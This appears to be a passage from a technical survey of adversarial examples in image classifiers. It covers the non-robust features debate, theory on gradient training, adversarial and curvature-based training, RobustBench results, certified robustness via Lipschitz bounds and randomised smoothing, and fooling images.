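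Ilyas and colleagues defined a feature as any function f from inputs to numbers, scaled to mean 0 and variance 1. For classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is clearly positive. It is robustly useful if that average stays positive after an attacker has changed every input as harmfully as the budget allows. In the example, x2 is useful but non-robust. Standard training selects features only for usefulness, so a network will learn useful but non-robust features wherever the data contain them.

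They tried to separate the robust and non-robust features in CIFAR-10 and trained ResNet-50 networks on the results. To keep only the robust features, they recorded the values in the last layer before the logits of an adversarially trained network for each training image. They then adjusted the pixels of a different, randomly chosen training image until the network's values matched the recorded ones. The new image kept the label of the image it had come to match. Any other pattern in it came from the random starting image, so it had no connection with the label. As a control, they repeated the process with a standard network.

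| Training images | Training method | Unaltered test images | ℓ2 budget 0.25 | ℓ2 budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Standard | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Original | Adversarial | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Rebuilt with the adversarially trained network | Standard | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Rebuilt with the standard network | Standard | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

Standard training on the rebuilt images produced a fairly robust network, while the same training on the original images produced almost no robustness. Stronger attacks, with up to 2,500 steps, lowered accuracy by no more than two points. The vulnerability therefore depends on the data as well as on how networks learn.

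A second pair of datasets kept only the non-robust features. The researchers altered each training image by at most 0.5 in ℓ2 until a standard network gave it a chosen wrong label, then recorded that label as the true one. To a person, every image in the new sets is mislabelled. In one set, they picked the wrong label at random, and in the other they always used the next class on the list, so every cat was labelled "deer" and every bird "cat". They then trained new networks on these sets and tested them on ordinary images with correct labels.

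| Training set | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet images in nine broad classes |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random wrong labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, next-class labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

If the network in the last row had learned what a person sees in its training images, it would have called new cats "deer" and scored close to zero. It could have learned to recognise cats only from the faint changes made to pictures of birds, so those changes must contain patterns that real cats also have. This suggests that attacks transfer because networks trained on the same kind of data would find the same patterns. The researchers found support for this when they trained five network designs on the next-class images of a ResNet-50. The ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often fooled the designs that had learned most from those images.

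### Replies to the feature account

*Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) checked whether visible features had leaked into the mislabelled sets. A targeted attack may add a trace of the target class's robust features, such as a slight blue tint toward "airplane", and when labels are random, the rest of the image gives no consistent evidence against that trace. Goh trained a linear model that could use only ten provably robust features. On ordinary test images, where guessing gives 10%, the model reached 23.5% accuracy after training on the set with random labels and 6.81% after training on the next-class set. Goh compared the 23.5% with a total of 88%, but that total is for the ImageNet subset. The CIFAR-10 total is 63.3%, so leakage could account for more than a third of it, which makes the next-class result the more reliable evidence.

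Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, accepted that the usual attacks exploit real features and showed that others don't. He altered the PGD step to push one network toward the wrong label while keeping ten others, identical except for their random initializations, on the right one. The attack still fooled its target about 99% of the time. He then repeated the next-class experiment with perturbations of up to 8/255 in ℓ∞ and a large 2.5 in ℓ2.

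| Attack that altered the training images | Transfers to a new network | New network's accuracy, true labels | New network's accuracy, next-class labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, ℓ∞ | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, ℓ∞ | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, ℓ2 | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, ℓ2 | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

Networks trained on his images learned only what a person would have learned from them, that cats are called "deer". So some of a network's errors close to its images reflect no pattern in the data.

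He also built a task with no fragile features. The images were all black or all white with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels were wrong. With pixel values near −1 or +1, a simple linear rule withstands ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.9. A ResNet-18 was robust after one pass through the data. Once it had been trained to fit 99.9% of the training labels, including the wrong ones, a change of 0.01 altered its answer on nearly every test image. This repeats, on a deep network, Tanay and Griffin's experiment with noise images.

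In *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), the MIT group accepted Nakkiran's results and narrowed its claim. It argued that the data really do contain fragile features, which would remain even if every flaw in training were removed, but it did not claim that every adversarial example is a feature or that the data alone are responsible. The group also noted that Nakkiran's images, which do not transfer between models and from which a model learns nothing useful, are consistent with the link it had proposed between transfer and learning.

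*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) also separates adversarial examples that use features of the data from "adversarial bugs", which are blind spots of a particular set of weights.

Shamir and colleagues proposed a purely geometric explanation of the mislabelled images, with no notion of features. The first network's boundary passes a short distance ε below the cats and the same distance above the guacamole. The attack moves every cat down by 2ε and every bowl of guacamole up by 2ε, and swaps the labels. The boundary of a second network trained on the moved images has to pass between them and the manifold, where the first network's boundary already was, so the second network labels the original images correctly.

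Nakkiran's experiment is a problem for this reading. His changes also carried nearly every image across the first network's boundary, yet the second network got only 2.5% of ordinary images right, so crossing the boundary can't be enough to teach the second network to classify them. The changes also have to move images in a direction that many images and many networks share. If moving in that direction is evidence of "cat" in ordinary photographs as well, it is hard to see how the direction differs from a non-robust feature.

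### What theorems establish about training

The experiments can't establish whether gradient training must produce such surfaces. Theorems about simplified networks partly answer this question, beginning with the case of an untrained network.

Bartlett and colleagues proved that a short gradient step flips the output of a ReLU network with random weights. For a CIFAR-10 image, the step is 1.8% of the image's length, times a constant that grows with depth. A new network is therefore fragile at almost any input, and training has to remove that fragility wherever it matters. In the toy case, the random starting value of 5 was this initial fragility, and the data never changed it. The theorem covers fully connected networks of fixed depth with one output and no layer extremely narrow compared with the widest. It does not show how much fragility training removes.

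A 2023 result by Melamed and others extended the toy case to two-layer networks whose data lie in a flat subspace, and found them vulnerable at right angles to it. Haldar, Xing and Song (2024), in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, replied that this vulnerability comes from large starting weights and from stopping early. They relied on a 2020 theorem by Lyu and Li about the end point of training. If gradient descent on the usual loss gets far enough, and some smoothness conditions hold, the weights θ of a ReLU network approach (apart from their overall scale) a solution to the optimality conditions of this problem:

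minimise ½‖θ‖², subject to a margin of at least 1 on every training example

In a two-layer network, this makes the weights of every hidden unit a weighted sum of training examples. If all examples have x2 = 0, their weighted sums do too, so the tilt disappears in the limit. The toy case needed 485 million steps to come close to that limit, so Haldar and colleagues acknowledge that the starting weights still matter in practice.

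Researchers call gradient training's preference for particular solutions its implicit bias. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (2022) proves that a bias toward small weights can lead training to a fragile network even where a robust one exists, though one might expect such a bias to favour robustness.

The mechanism appears in a linear classifier trained on m examples at right angles to one another, each of length √d, with labels +1 and −1. The smallest weights that give every example a margin of 1 are the sum of the examples, each multiplied by its label, divided by d. Each example is then √(d/m) from the boundary. Any two examples are √(2d) apart, so a classifier that gave each input the label of the nearest example would withstand changes of up to √(d/2). With d = 3,072 and 1,000 examples, the linear classifier withstands changes of up to 1.75 and the nearest-example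 classifier 39.2. The shortest successful attack on the linear classifier is the same for all examples of a class. For a positive example, it subtracts a thousandth of every positive example and adds a thousandth of every negative one, and for a negative example it does the reverse. No linear classifier could do better on these data, but a ReLU network could, by giving each example its own unit with a threshold. The 2022 proof shows that a two-layer ReLU network, in the limit of training, still responds strongly along this combined direction.

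The proof needs examples that are nearly at right angles to each other. If there are m examples with d input values each, and p is the largest overlap (inner product) between two different examples, mp has to be smaller than d. That is possible when there are fewer examples than input values. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with 3,072 input values each, so it is far outside the range of the proof. A 2023 paper by Frei and others replaced separate examples with clusters, which lets the number of examples grow.

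Haldar and colleagues started from that clustered setting and added unused dimensions. Their data vary in d dimensions but sit in a D-dimensional space, and each cluster has its own small random shift in all D coordinates. The hidden weights are sums of examples, so they pick up a component along these shifts. On ordinary images, that component adds little more than a constant to each unit's input, but an attacker can change this contribution at will by moving an image in the unused dimensions. They prove that the network remains accurate on new examples from the clusters, while the change needed to fool it shrinks as D − d grows, toward zero for an ℓ∞ attacker.

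This is a proof of something like boundary tilting after full training. It predicts that extra resolution without extra detail makes networks more fragile, as Simon-Gabriel and colleagues had seen when they copied pixels. But its conditions are far from real data. With two clusters and the unstated constants set to 1, they can hold only if d is at least in the tens of thousands, and Haldar and colleagues' own estimates for CIFAR-10 put d between 9 and 32. The result also covers only two classes and networks with a single hidden layer.

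### Where the accounts conflict and where they agree

Overfitting and fragile features can each explain some adversarial examples. An overfitted direction doesn't help predict the class of new images, but the next-class experiment found sensitive directions that do. Overfitting therefore can't explain every adversarial example, and better regularisation alone won't remove the weakness. Nakkiran's black and white images show equally clearly that fragile features can't explain every example either. The share of each kind in a standard network probably depends on the attack. Ordinary PGD tends to exploit fragile features, since the examples it produces transfer to other networks and can be used to train a new one.

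The manifold accounts and the feature account can both describe the same attack. They would conflict if natural images never varied in the attack's direction, because such a direction can't predict anything. But real images vary a little in nearly every direction, and an autoencoder discards the small variations first. In the example with weights (1, 200), an autoencoder with a one-number code would keep x1 and drop x2, so an attack along x2 would count as leaving the manifold even though x2 is the better predictor. Shamir and colleagues themselves match the directions off the manifold with non-robust features. Haldar's cluster shifts also fit both accounts, because they lie in the unused dimensions but recur in every new example of a cluster, so they predict its label.

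Gorton and Lewis's superposition account concerns what happens inside a network, so it need not contradict the other explanations. A layer of 100 dimensions that stores 1,000 features can't make all their directions perpendicular. Two random directions in 100 dimensions overlap by about 0.08 on average, so each feature's reading includes a little of all the others. An attacker who changes the 999 other features by 0.02 each, with the signs chosen to add up, raises the reading by about 1.6. If a full-strength feature reads 1, the layer now registers something that isn't in the image. The linear explanation uses the same arithmetic, with pixels in place of features. These errors, like Nakkiran's, would be specific to one network's weights, unless separately trained networks pack their features in similar ways.

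Researchers still disagree about what training on attacked images does. Ilyas and colleagues hold that it makes a network learn different features. Shamir and colleagues hold that the boundary stays much the same but its dimples get deeper. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that such training removes the tilt along directions in which the data vary little.

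The robust network trained on rebuilt images seems to support the feature account, because it was trained without attacks, but a geometric explanation is also possible. Each rebuilt image started from a random one and kept much of its fine detail, so the rebuilt images varied in the fragile directions independently of their labels. In the toy case, if x2 varied at random with a standard deviation of 1, the classifier with weights (1, 5) would get 42% of its examples wrong, and training would tend to shrink the second weight.

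## Training for a flatter surface and proving limits on its slope, 2017 to 2026

Standard training left the second weight of the toy classifier at 5 because no training example varied in that input. An attacker does vary it. Adversarial training therefore attacks each image before the network learns from it. Mądry and colleagues wrote this in 2017 as one problem nested inside another:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

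The inner maximum is the runtime attack, with the weights θ fixed. The outer minimum is training, which adjusts θ to lower the loss that the attack reached. In practice, training runs PGD on an image and then takes an ordinary training step on the result. Danskin's theorem justifies this for smooth losses, because it shows that the slope of the worst-case loss with respect to the weights equals the slope of the ordinary loss at the worst-case input. ReLU networks don't meet the theorem's conditions and PGD finds only an approximate maximum, but the attacked loss still fell steadily during training.

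The toy classifier has weights (1, 5) and examples at (1, 0) and (−1, 0). An ℓ∞ attacker can lower its margin by ε(|w1| + |w2|). With ε = 0.5, the margin at (1, 0) falls from 1 to −2, so the attack succeeds. The loss on the attacked examples depends on the second weight, and gradient steps of size 1 shrink that weight to zero in about 50 steps, while the first weight grows to about 6. The decision boundary is then vertical and at a distance of 1 from each example.

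On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues attacked each training image with seven PGD steps, within the usual budget of 8/255. This takes eight gradient calculations per image, compared with one in standard training. The network classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 95.2% for the same design with standard training. Its accuracy fell to 56.1% under a one-step attack and 45.8% under 20 steps of PGD.

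Network size mattered more than it does in standard training. The smallest networks gave every image the same label when trained against PGD, although standard training made them accurate classifiers. A boundary that separates whole boxes is more complicated than one that separates single points.

### What attacks during training do to curvature

The boundary measurements in an earlier section showed that adversarial training moves the boundary away from images and flattens it. In *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018) examined its effect on the loss surface. They trained a ResNet-18 normally on CIFAR-10, then trained it for 20 more passes on adversarial examples. At 100 test images, they estimated the eigenvalues of the loss's Hessian with respect to the input by comparing gradients a finite distance apart. A few eigenvalues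 were large before the extra passes, and the curvature was much lower afterwards.

At a budget of 4/255, the original network's accuracy was 38.0% under a one-step attack and 0.2% under 20 steps of PGD. After the extra passes, these rose to 61.0% and 56.9%. The one-step attack now lowered accuracy almost as much as PGD, because on a nearly straight surface the slope at the image already points toward the worst corner of the box.

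This seems to contradict the linear explanation of 2014, which blamed the weakness on networks being too straight. A short formula removes most of the conflict. Suppose the loss has to rise by c before the answer changes, its slope at the image is g, and its curvature is ν in the direction of that slope. Under a quadratic approximation, the distance to the wrong answer is

(g/ν) · (√(1 + 2νc/g²) − 1)

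With slope g = 1 and c = 1, the distance is 1 when the curvature ν is close to zero, 0.62 when ν = 2 and 0.36 when ν = 10. With no curvature and twice the slope, it is 0.5. A steep surface is therefore dangerous even without curvature, and upward curvature further shortens the distance to a wrong answer. The 2014 explanation was about steepness. The formula is exact only if the gradient lies along the most curved direction. The measured cosine between the two was 0.43 before the extra passes and 0.90 after them, compared with about 0.02 expected for two random directions.

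To test whether low curvature causes robustness or merely accompanies it, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained for low curvature directly, without showing the network attacked images. Their method, CURE, adds this penalty to the ordinary loss ℓ:

‖∇ℓ(x + hz) − ∇ℓ(x)‖²

Here z is the sign of the gradient, scaled to length 1, and h is a step of 1.5 on the 255-step brightness scale. The penalty is large when the slope changes over that step. Penalising curvature in every direction would take many gradient calculations per image, so the researchers chose the one direction where they expected the surface to bend most. They started from a network with standard training and applied the penalty for 20 passes through the training data. The table gives accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images and under 20 steps of PGD at 8/255.

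| Training | ResNet-18, unaltered | WideResNet-28-10, unaltered | ResNet-18, attacked | WideResNet-28-10, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.9% | 94.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| CURE | 81.2% | 83.1% | 36.3% | 41.4% |
| Adversarial | 79.4% | 87.3% | 43.7% | 45.8% |

The wider CURE network kept 44.5% accuracy under an attack that uses no gradients. This attack was weaker than PGD, so there is no sign of gradient masking. AutoAttack later lowered the accuracy to 38.50%, according to RobustBench. That is still most of the accuracy under attack that adversarial training achieved, and it is good evidence that reducing curvature produces robustness.

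In *Exploring Perceptual Straightness in Learned Visual Representations*, Harrington, DuTell and colleagues (2023) followed the path that a network's internal responses take from one video frame to the next. They found that the path turned less in adversarially trained image classifiers than in standard ones. This is the curvature of a path through the network's responses, so it can't be compared with the curvature of the loss.

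### Penalising the error of a straight-line forecast

Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, penalised curvature over the whole budget. Their measure is the largest error one can make by predicting the loss from the slope at the image:

γ(ε, x) = max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of |ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) − δ·∇ℓ(x)|

By simple algebra, no change δ within the budget can raise the loss by more than |δ·∇ℓ(x)| + γ. Their training loss therefore contains both parts, with δ* standing for the change at which the forecast is worst:

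ℓ(x) + λγ(ε, x) + μ|δ*·∇ℓ(x)|

Finding δ* also takes gradient steps, but far fewer. On ImageNet at 4/255, two steps were enough, while adversarial training used 30. Training took 7 hours instead of 36 on the same 128 chips. Robust accuracy was 47.0%, compared with 39.7% for adversarial training, and accuracy on unaltered images was 72.7%, compared with 69.2%. These accuracies come from only the first 1,000 test images. On CIFAR-10, the method reached 52.81% under the strongest attack, compared with 49.79% for an adversarially trained network of the same design. AutoAttack later gave 52.84% for the CIFAR-10 network, so the original evaluation was sound, which was uncommon in 2019.

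When Qin and colleagues moved from their weaker attacks to their strongest one, their own CIFAR-10 network also lost less accuracy than an adversarially trained one, 2.18 points compared with 5.64.

Neither penalty fully isolates flatness, because both act on the loss, which can curve even where the margin is straight. Take a two-class network whose margin falls in a straight line from 4 at the image to 0 at the edge of the budget. The loss rises from 0.018 to 0.693, but the slope at the image predicts a rise of only 0.072, because the loss is nearly flat when the network is confident. The forecast error is 0.60, all of it caused by the softmax formula. To reduce γ in this case, training has to make the margin fall less within the budget, which means a gentler slope. Qin and colleagues proved that under a quadratic approximation γ also limits the slope term, and on CIFAR-10 a network trained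 on γ alone reached 44.50%. The experiments therefore show that a flatter *loss* makes a network robust, but not how much of the gain comes from a straighter margin and how much from a less steep one.

### One-step training and the surface it bends

Adversarial training would take much less computation if one gradient step were enough. Qin and colleagues trained the same CIFAR-10 design with different numbers of attack steps and tested every network with their strongest attack.

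| Attack steps in training | Robust accuracy | Unaltered images |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 84.42% |
| 2 | 0.0% | 83.67% |
| 4 | 45.91% | 87.70% |
| 8 | 46.03% | 87.20% |
| 16 | 46.14% | 86.78% |

When networks were trained on attacks of one or two steps, the forecast error γ was around 10, and with four or more steps it was around 0.1. Training on the weak attacks had bent the networks' surfaces until those attacks failed, as it had with the ImageNet network in the section on hidden gradients. In this training failure, called catastrophic overfitting, accuracy against PGD falls to almost nothing within a few passes through the data, while accuracy on unaltered images holds up.

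In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) examined the bent surface along the attack's direction by taking a network that had failed in this way at a budget of 8/255 and varying the size of the single gradient step. Accuracy dropped sharply at a step of 2/255 and was high again at 6/255. In the opposite direction, it was high at 2/255 and low at 6/255. The training step had always jumped over the errors at 2/255, a quarter of the way to the edge of the budget. Accuracy at the training step size can even exceed accuracy on unaltered images, since the network has in effect learned to recognise the altered ones.

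They call this "epsilon overfitting" and blame training steps of a fixed, fairly large size. Earlier remedies added a random starting point, a larger amount of noise or a penalty on changes in the gradient. SORA adjusts the step size to the curvature. If the slope along the step shrinks at a constant rate, the loss peaks where the slope reaches zero, and two measurements are enough to find that point. Suppose the slope is 10 at the start and 6 after a step of 0.02. It will reach zero at 0.05, and a longer step would overshoot the peak. In general,

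best step = 0.02 / (1 − slope after ÷ slope before)

up to a maximum of twice the budget. Each colour value then moves by a random amount between zero and the best step, so that the network can't adapt to one size. The calculation is rough. It uses slopes from the previous batch of images, and the 0.02 is a constant rather than the size of the step just taken. In exchange, it costs almost nothing, since training computes both gradients anyway.

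Teymourian and colleagues use the same two gradients as an early warning by tracking the cosine between the gradient before the step and the gradient after it. On a straight surface, the cosine is close to 1. In one CIFAR-10 run with one-step training, it began to fall at about batch 3,775, and the accuracies under one-step and PGD attacks visibly separated only at about batch 3,825. The 50-batch warning is short, but long enough for a program to adjust the step automatically.

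SORA's advantage is clearest on images that differ from the usual test sets. PathMNIST contains small pictures of human tissue, and ImageNet-100 is a 100-class subset of ImageNet. All figures are for a budget of 8/255, with attacked accuracy measured by AutoAttack.

| One-step method | PathMNIST, unaltered | PathMNIST, attacked | ImageNet-100, unaltered | ImageNet-100, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
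| Plain gradient sign step | 36.54% | 0.42% | 15.98% | 0.00% |
| Larger random noise first (N-FGSM) | 74.86% | 1.90% | 49.38% | 15.52% |
| Penalty on abnormal examples (AAER) | 81.43% | 1.89% | 48.26% | 17.18% |
| SORA | 84.88% | 35.54% | 57.26% | 18.56% |

On CIFAR-10, SORA chose the longest allowed step almost throughout, so the surface there was straight enough without an adaptive step. On PathMNIST, it kept adjusting the step length, and without this adjustment, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45.56% to 17.23%. The 45.56% is about ten points above the AutoAttack figure in the table, whereas the gap for the CIFAR-10 network of 2017 was under two points. The PathMNIST surface is therefore probably still bent enough to weaken a plain PGD attack.

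### Curvature in the activation function

A network's curvature comes from its activation functions, since everything else in it is close to linear. The ReLU has a sharp kink, and smooth replacements spread the bend over a range of inputs. Yu, Su and Zhu (2026), in *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, varied the sharpness of the bend in three families of smooth functions. The simplest is

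(1/α) · ln(1 + e^(αx))

whose second derivative is highest at zero, where it equals α/4. As α grows, the function approaches the ReLU. With adversarial training on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two network designs and three training methods, robust accuracy rose with the maximum second derivative, peaked when it was between 4 and 10, and then declined. At a value of 7, the three families scored between 54.49% and 54.79% under AutoAttack on a ResNet-18. The ReLU scored 51.37%, and GELU, a popular smooth function, 51.69%.

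A gain of three points from changing one formula is large for this field, though each setting had only one training run. The result is more convincing than Yu, Su and Zhu's explanation that low values of α make a network too nearly linear to represent what it needs. A network with α = 28 can exactly copy one with α = 4 if its signals are scaled down sevenfold, so both can represent the same response surfaces. The preferred range must come from how training behaves when weights start at a certain size and a penalty keeps them small.

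They point to sharper curvature of the loss to explain the decline above 10. They measured that curvature over the weights, in networks with standard training, so it isn't the curvature an attacker encounters. Their measurements are consistent with the link, described in the first section, between flat weight landscapes and smaller robustness gaps, but they do not show that the surface over inputs became flatter.

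### Where the scores stand

The CIFAR-10 table of RobustBench, as stored in April 2026, covers eight years of work at 8/255. These entries mark the main steps. The last column gives the lowest accuracy that any known attack had produced.

| Year | Training data | Unaltered images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | CIFAR-10 (the network of Mądry and colleagues) | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | CIFAR-10 (local linearity penalty) | 86.28% | 52.84% |
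| 2020 | CIFAR-10 | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| 2020 | CIFAR-10 and extra real images | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 2023 | CIFAR-10 and 50 million generated images | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 2024 | CIFAR-10 and 300 million generated images | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The two 2020 networks have the same design, but the one trained with extra data scores almost nine points higher. One newer entry reaches 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack, but it includes a step-like operation, and an attack that approximates that operation's gradient lowers the network's accuracy to 73.10%. The randomised oscillator network described earlier has a higher reported score, but this table excludes it because its outputs are random. *VanillaBench*, a July study of the leaderboard (Bunzel, 2026), found that the newest network there dates from 2024.

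The 73.71% comes from Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They trained hundreds of networks of different sizes on different amounts of generated data and fitted the results with a formula of the kind used for language models:

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images, and E is the loss that remains however large N and D become. The quality of the generated images changes B and E. According to the fit, the previous record holder was too large for its training budget. A network with 79 million weights, trained on more images with the same computing budget, reached 71.59%, compared with 70.69% for the record holder, which had 267 million weights.

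The same formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, even with perfect generated images and unlimited computing. Getting close would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best chips of 2024. Training the record network took a little over 10²¹ operations. The details of the prediction deserve little trust because it extrapolates across nine powers of ten, and two versions of the formula gave different values for E (0.48 and 0.52). The conclusion that more computing alone brings slow gains is safer.

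To find out why the curve levels off, Bartoldson and colleagues examined the 2,629 attacked test images that had fooled their best network. Three members of the team classified these images and got about 64% right on average, 25 points worse than on the same images before the attack. The team judged 727 of the images invalid because they no longer showed their original class. For example, a horse had turned into something else or become unrecognisable. In 39% of the invalid images, most of the three people had made the same wrong choice as the network.

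If people would have classified the other 7,371 images correctly, human accuracy under this attack is 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling. That assumption is untested and the judges were three of the researchers, so the agreement may be partly luck. The attack was also designed to fool the network, and one that could use a person's own gradients would presumably lower human accuracy further. Still, the images show that 8/255 is no longer a harmless budget once a network is fairly robust, because attacks that work on such a network also change what people see. With the invalid images removed, the network's accuracy rises only from 73.71% to 79.49%, so most of its errors are on images that people can still read.

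### The cost in ordinary accuracy

Robust networks make more mistakes than standard networks on unaltered images, and papers rarely compare the two. Bunzel compared all 186 networks on RobustBench with standard networks. The table gives the average difference in accuracy on unaltered images, in percentage points.

| Test | Networks | Against the best standard network | Against a standard network of matching design |
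|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | −12.01 | −7.59 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | −7.71 | −3.50 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | −29.47 | −17.47 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | −17.88 | −8.52 |

The last column is the better estimate of how much adversarial training reduces accuracy, since the best standard networks are often much larger and use more data. The estimate is approximate because about half of the matches use a similar design when nobody had published a figure for the exact one. On CIFAR-100, keeping only exact matches narrows the gap to 13.96 points.

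Averages over eight years also overstate how much accuracy robust networks now lose on CIFAR-10, the easiest test. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 networks average 93.65% on unaltered images, 5.85 points below the best standard network. On CIFAR-100, the corresponding gap is 21.21 points. The comparison may favor the newest networks, because they learned from hundreds of millions of generated images while the matching standard networks usually saw only 50,000.

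Combining a robust network with a standard one recovers part of the lost accuracy. One leaderboard entry that does this has an accuracy of 95.19% on unaltered images and 69.71% under attack.

### Guaranteed limits on slope

A better attack could lower every robust accuracy above, but it can't invalidate a proof of robustness. The simplest proofs use a Lipschitz constant L, a bound such that the margins at two inputs differ by at most L times the distance between them. If an image has margin m, the classifier gives the same answer at every point closer to it than m/L.

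On the toy surface, the margin at (1, 0) is 4, and the slope anywhere within distance r of that point is at most 8(1 + r). The margin therefore stays positive as long as 8r(1 + r) is below 4, which guarantees a radius of 0.37. The guarantee is correct but covers only about half the true distance to the boundary, 0.71, because it assumes the steepest slope in the region applies along the attacker's whole path.

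The usual way to bound the slope of a deep network is to find the largest factor by which each layer can stretch a distance, then multiply these factors together. The result can be far higher than the network's true maximum slope. Suppose one layer doubles its first input and halves its second, and the next layer does the opposite. Each layer can stretch a distance by a factor of 2, so the bound for the pair is 4, even though the two layers together leave the input unchanged. For a network of ten such pairs, the bound is about a million, although the network still returns its input unchanged.

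Designers can limit a network's slope by building it from layers that can't increase the distance between two inputs, then training for a large margin between the top two logits. *Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance Nets* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) does this for ℓ∞ budgets, using units that output the largest single difference between their input and a stored pattern. If no input value changes by more than ε, no unit's output or logit does either, so a margin above 2ε proves that the predicted class can't change. The networks reached 40.06% provable accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255.

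Another method tracks the lowest and highest value that each unit can take while the input varies within the budget. If the lowest possible logit of the correct class is above the highest possible logit of every other class, no attack can succeed. These ranges ignore how the units' values depend on each other. Two units that copy the same input always differ by zero, but the method allows a difference of 2ε in either direction. Training has to find weights that keep the ranges narrow, which greatly reduces accuracy. RobustBench lists a network of this type from 2020 with 44.73% accuracy on unaltered images and 32.24% provable accuracy. Its accuracy under AutoAttack is 32.64%, so about 40 of the 10,000 test images are neither proven safe nor successfully attacked.

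### Averaging the surface over noise

Randomised smoothing gives a limit on slope to any network, however jagged. The smoothed classifier adds random noise to the input many times, with standard deviation σ on each value, and answers with the class that the network chooses most often. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that if the top class wins a share p of the noisy copies, and p is above one half, then no ℓ2 change shorter than

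σΦ⁻¹(p)

can alter the answer. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33 and the radius is about 1.16.

If an attacker moves the image by r, the noisy copies come from a shifted cloud of points. The proof shows that, for a given p, the winning share falls the most when the network's boundary is flat and at right angles to the shift. Even then it falls only to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ), which reaches one half when r = σΦ⁻¹(p). Ford and colleagues used this flat-boundary formula, with p = 1 − μ, to estimate the distance to a network's nearest error. For the smoothed classifier, it gives a guaranteed minimum for that distance.

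Averaging over noise flattens the bumps and creases in the response surface. At σ = 0.5, the winning share p changes by at most 0.80 per unit of ℓ2 distance, for any underlying network.

Nobody can compute p exactly, so a program estimates it by classifying random noisy copies of the input. Even if all the copies get the same label, the guaranteed radius depends on how many there are. The table assumes σ = 0.5 and a 0.1% chance that the guarantee fails.

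| Noisy copies, all with the same label | Lowest plausible p | Guaranteed ℓ2 radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 1.23 |
| 100,000 | 0.99993 | 1.91 |

Each noisy copy takes one pass through the network, so a single guarantee can take 100,000 times as much computation as an ordinary prediction. More noise allows a larger radius for the same p, but it also lowers p because the network misclassifies more of the noisy copies.

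The guarantee weakens for ℓ∞ budgets as images grow. An ℓ∞ change of 8/255 can move a CIFAR-10 image by 1.74 in ℓ2, so an ℓ2 radius of 1.16 covers ℓ∞ changes of only about 5/255. On an ImageNet image, the same radius covers less than 1/255. Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020) proved in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* that other kinds of noise have the same limitation.

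Smoothing does better at ℓ2 budgets and works on large images. Cohen and colleagues guaranteed 49% accuracy on ImageNet for ℓ2 changes below 0.5. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) raised this to 71% by cleaning each noisy copy with a diffusion model and passing it to an ordinary classifier, without retraining either. An ℓ2 change of 0.5 spread evenly over an ImageNet image shifts each value by a third of one brightness step. The ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 that attackers use on the same images allows an ℓ2 change about 12 times as large.

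## How much of the input space a classifier is confident about, 2014 to 2026

Robust accuracy describes the response surface close to real images. But a classifier also gives an answer for every other possible input, including static, blank screens and pictures of things outside its classes. A class's confident region is the set of inputs for which the classifier's confidence in that class exceeds a chosen level. Since 2014, researchers have found that these regions contain vast numbers of inputs that no person would put in the class. A 2026 paper argues that adversarial examples exist because these regions are so large.

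### Fooling images

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, searched, without starting from a photograph, for images that a network would classify confidently. Their program kept the best image found so far for each class. It repeatedly changed one of these images at random and saved the result for any class in which the network's confidence had risen. Within 50 rounds, it had produced images that looked like static but that an MNIST network labelled as digits with 99.99% confidence.

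On ImageNet, AlexNet's median confidence over the 1,000 classes was only 21.59% after 20,000 rounds when the program changed each pixel separately. The median reached 88.11% after 5,000 rounds when a small second network drew each image by computing each pixel's colour from its position, which produces stripes, symmetry and repeated shapes. Some of these patterns hint at the class, such as red stitching on white for "baseball", but people would not recognise them without being told the answer. Gradient ascent also produced mostly unrecognisable images with 99.99% confidence.

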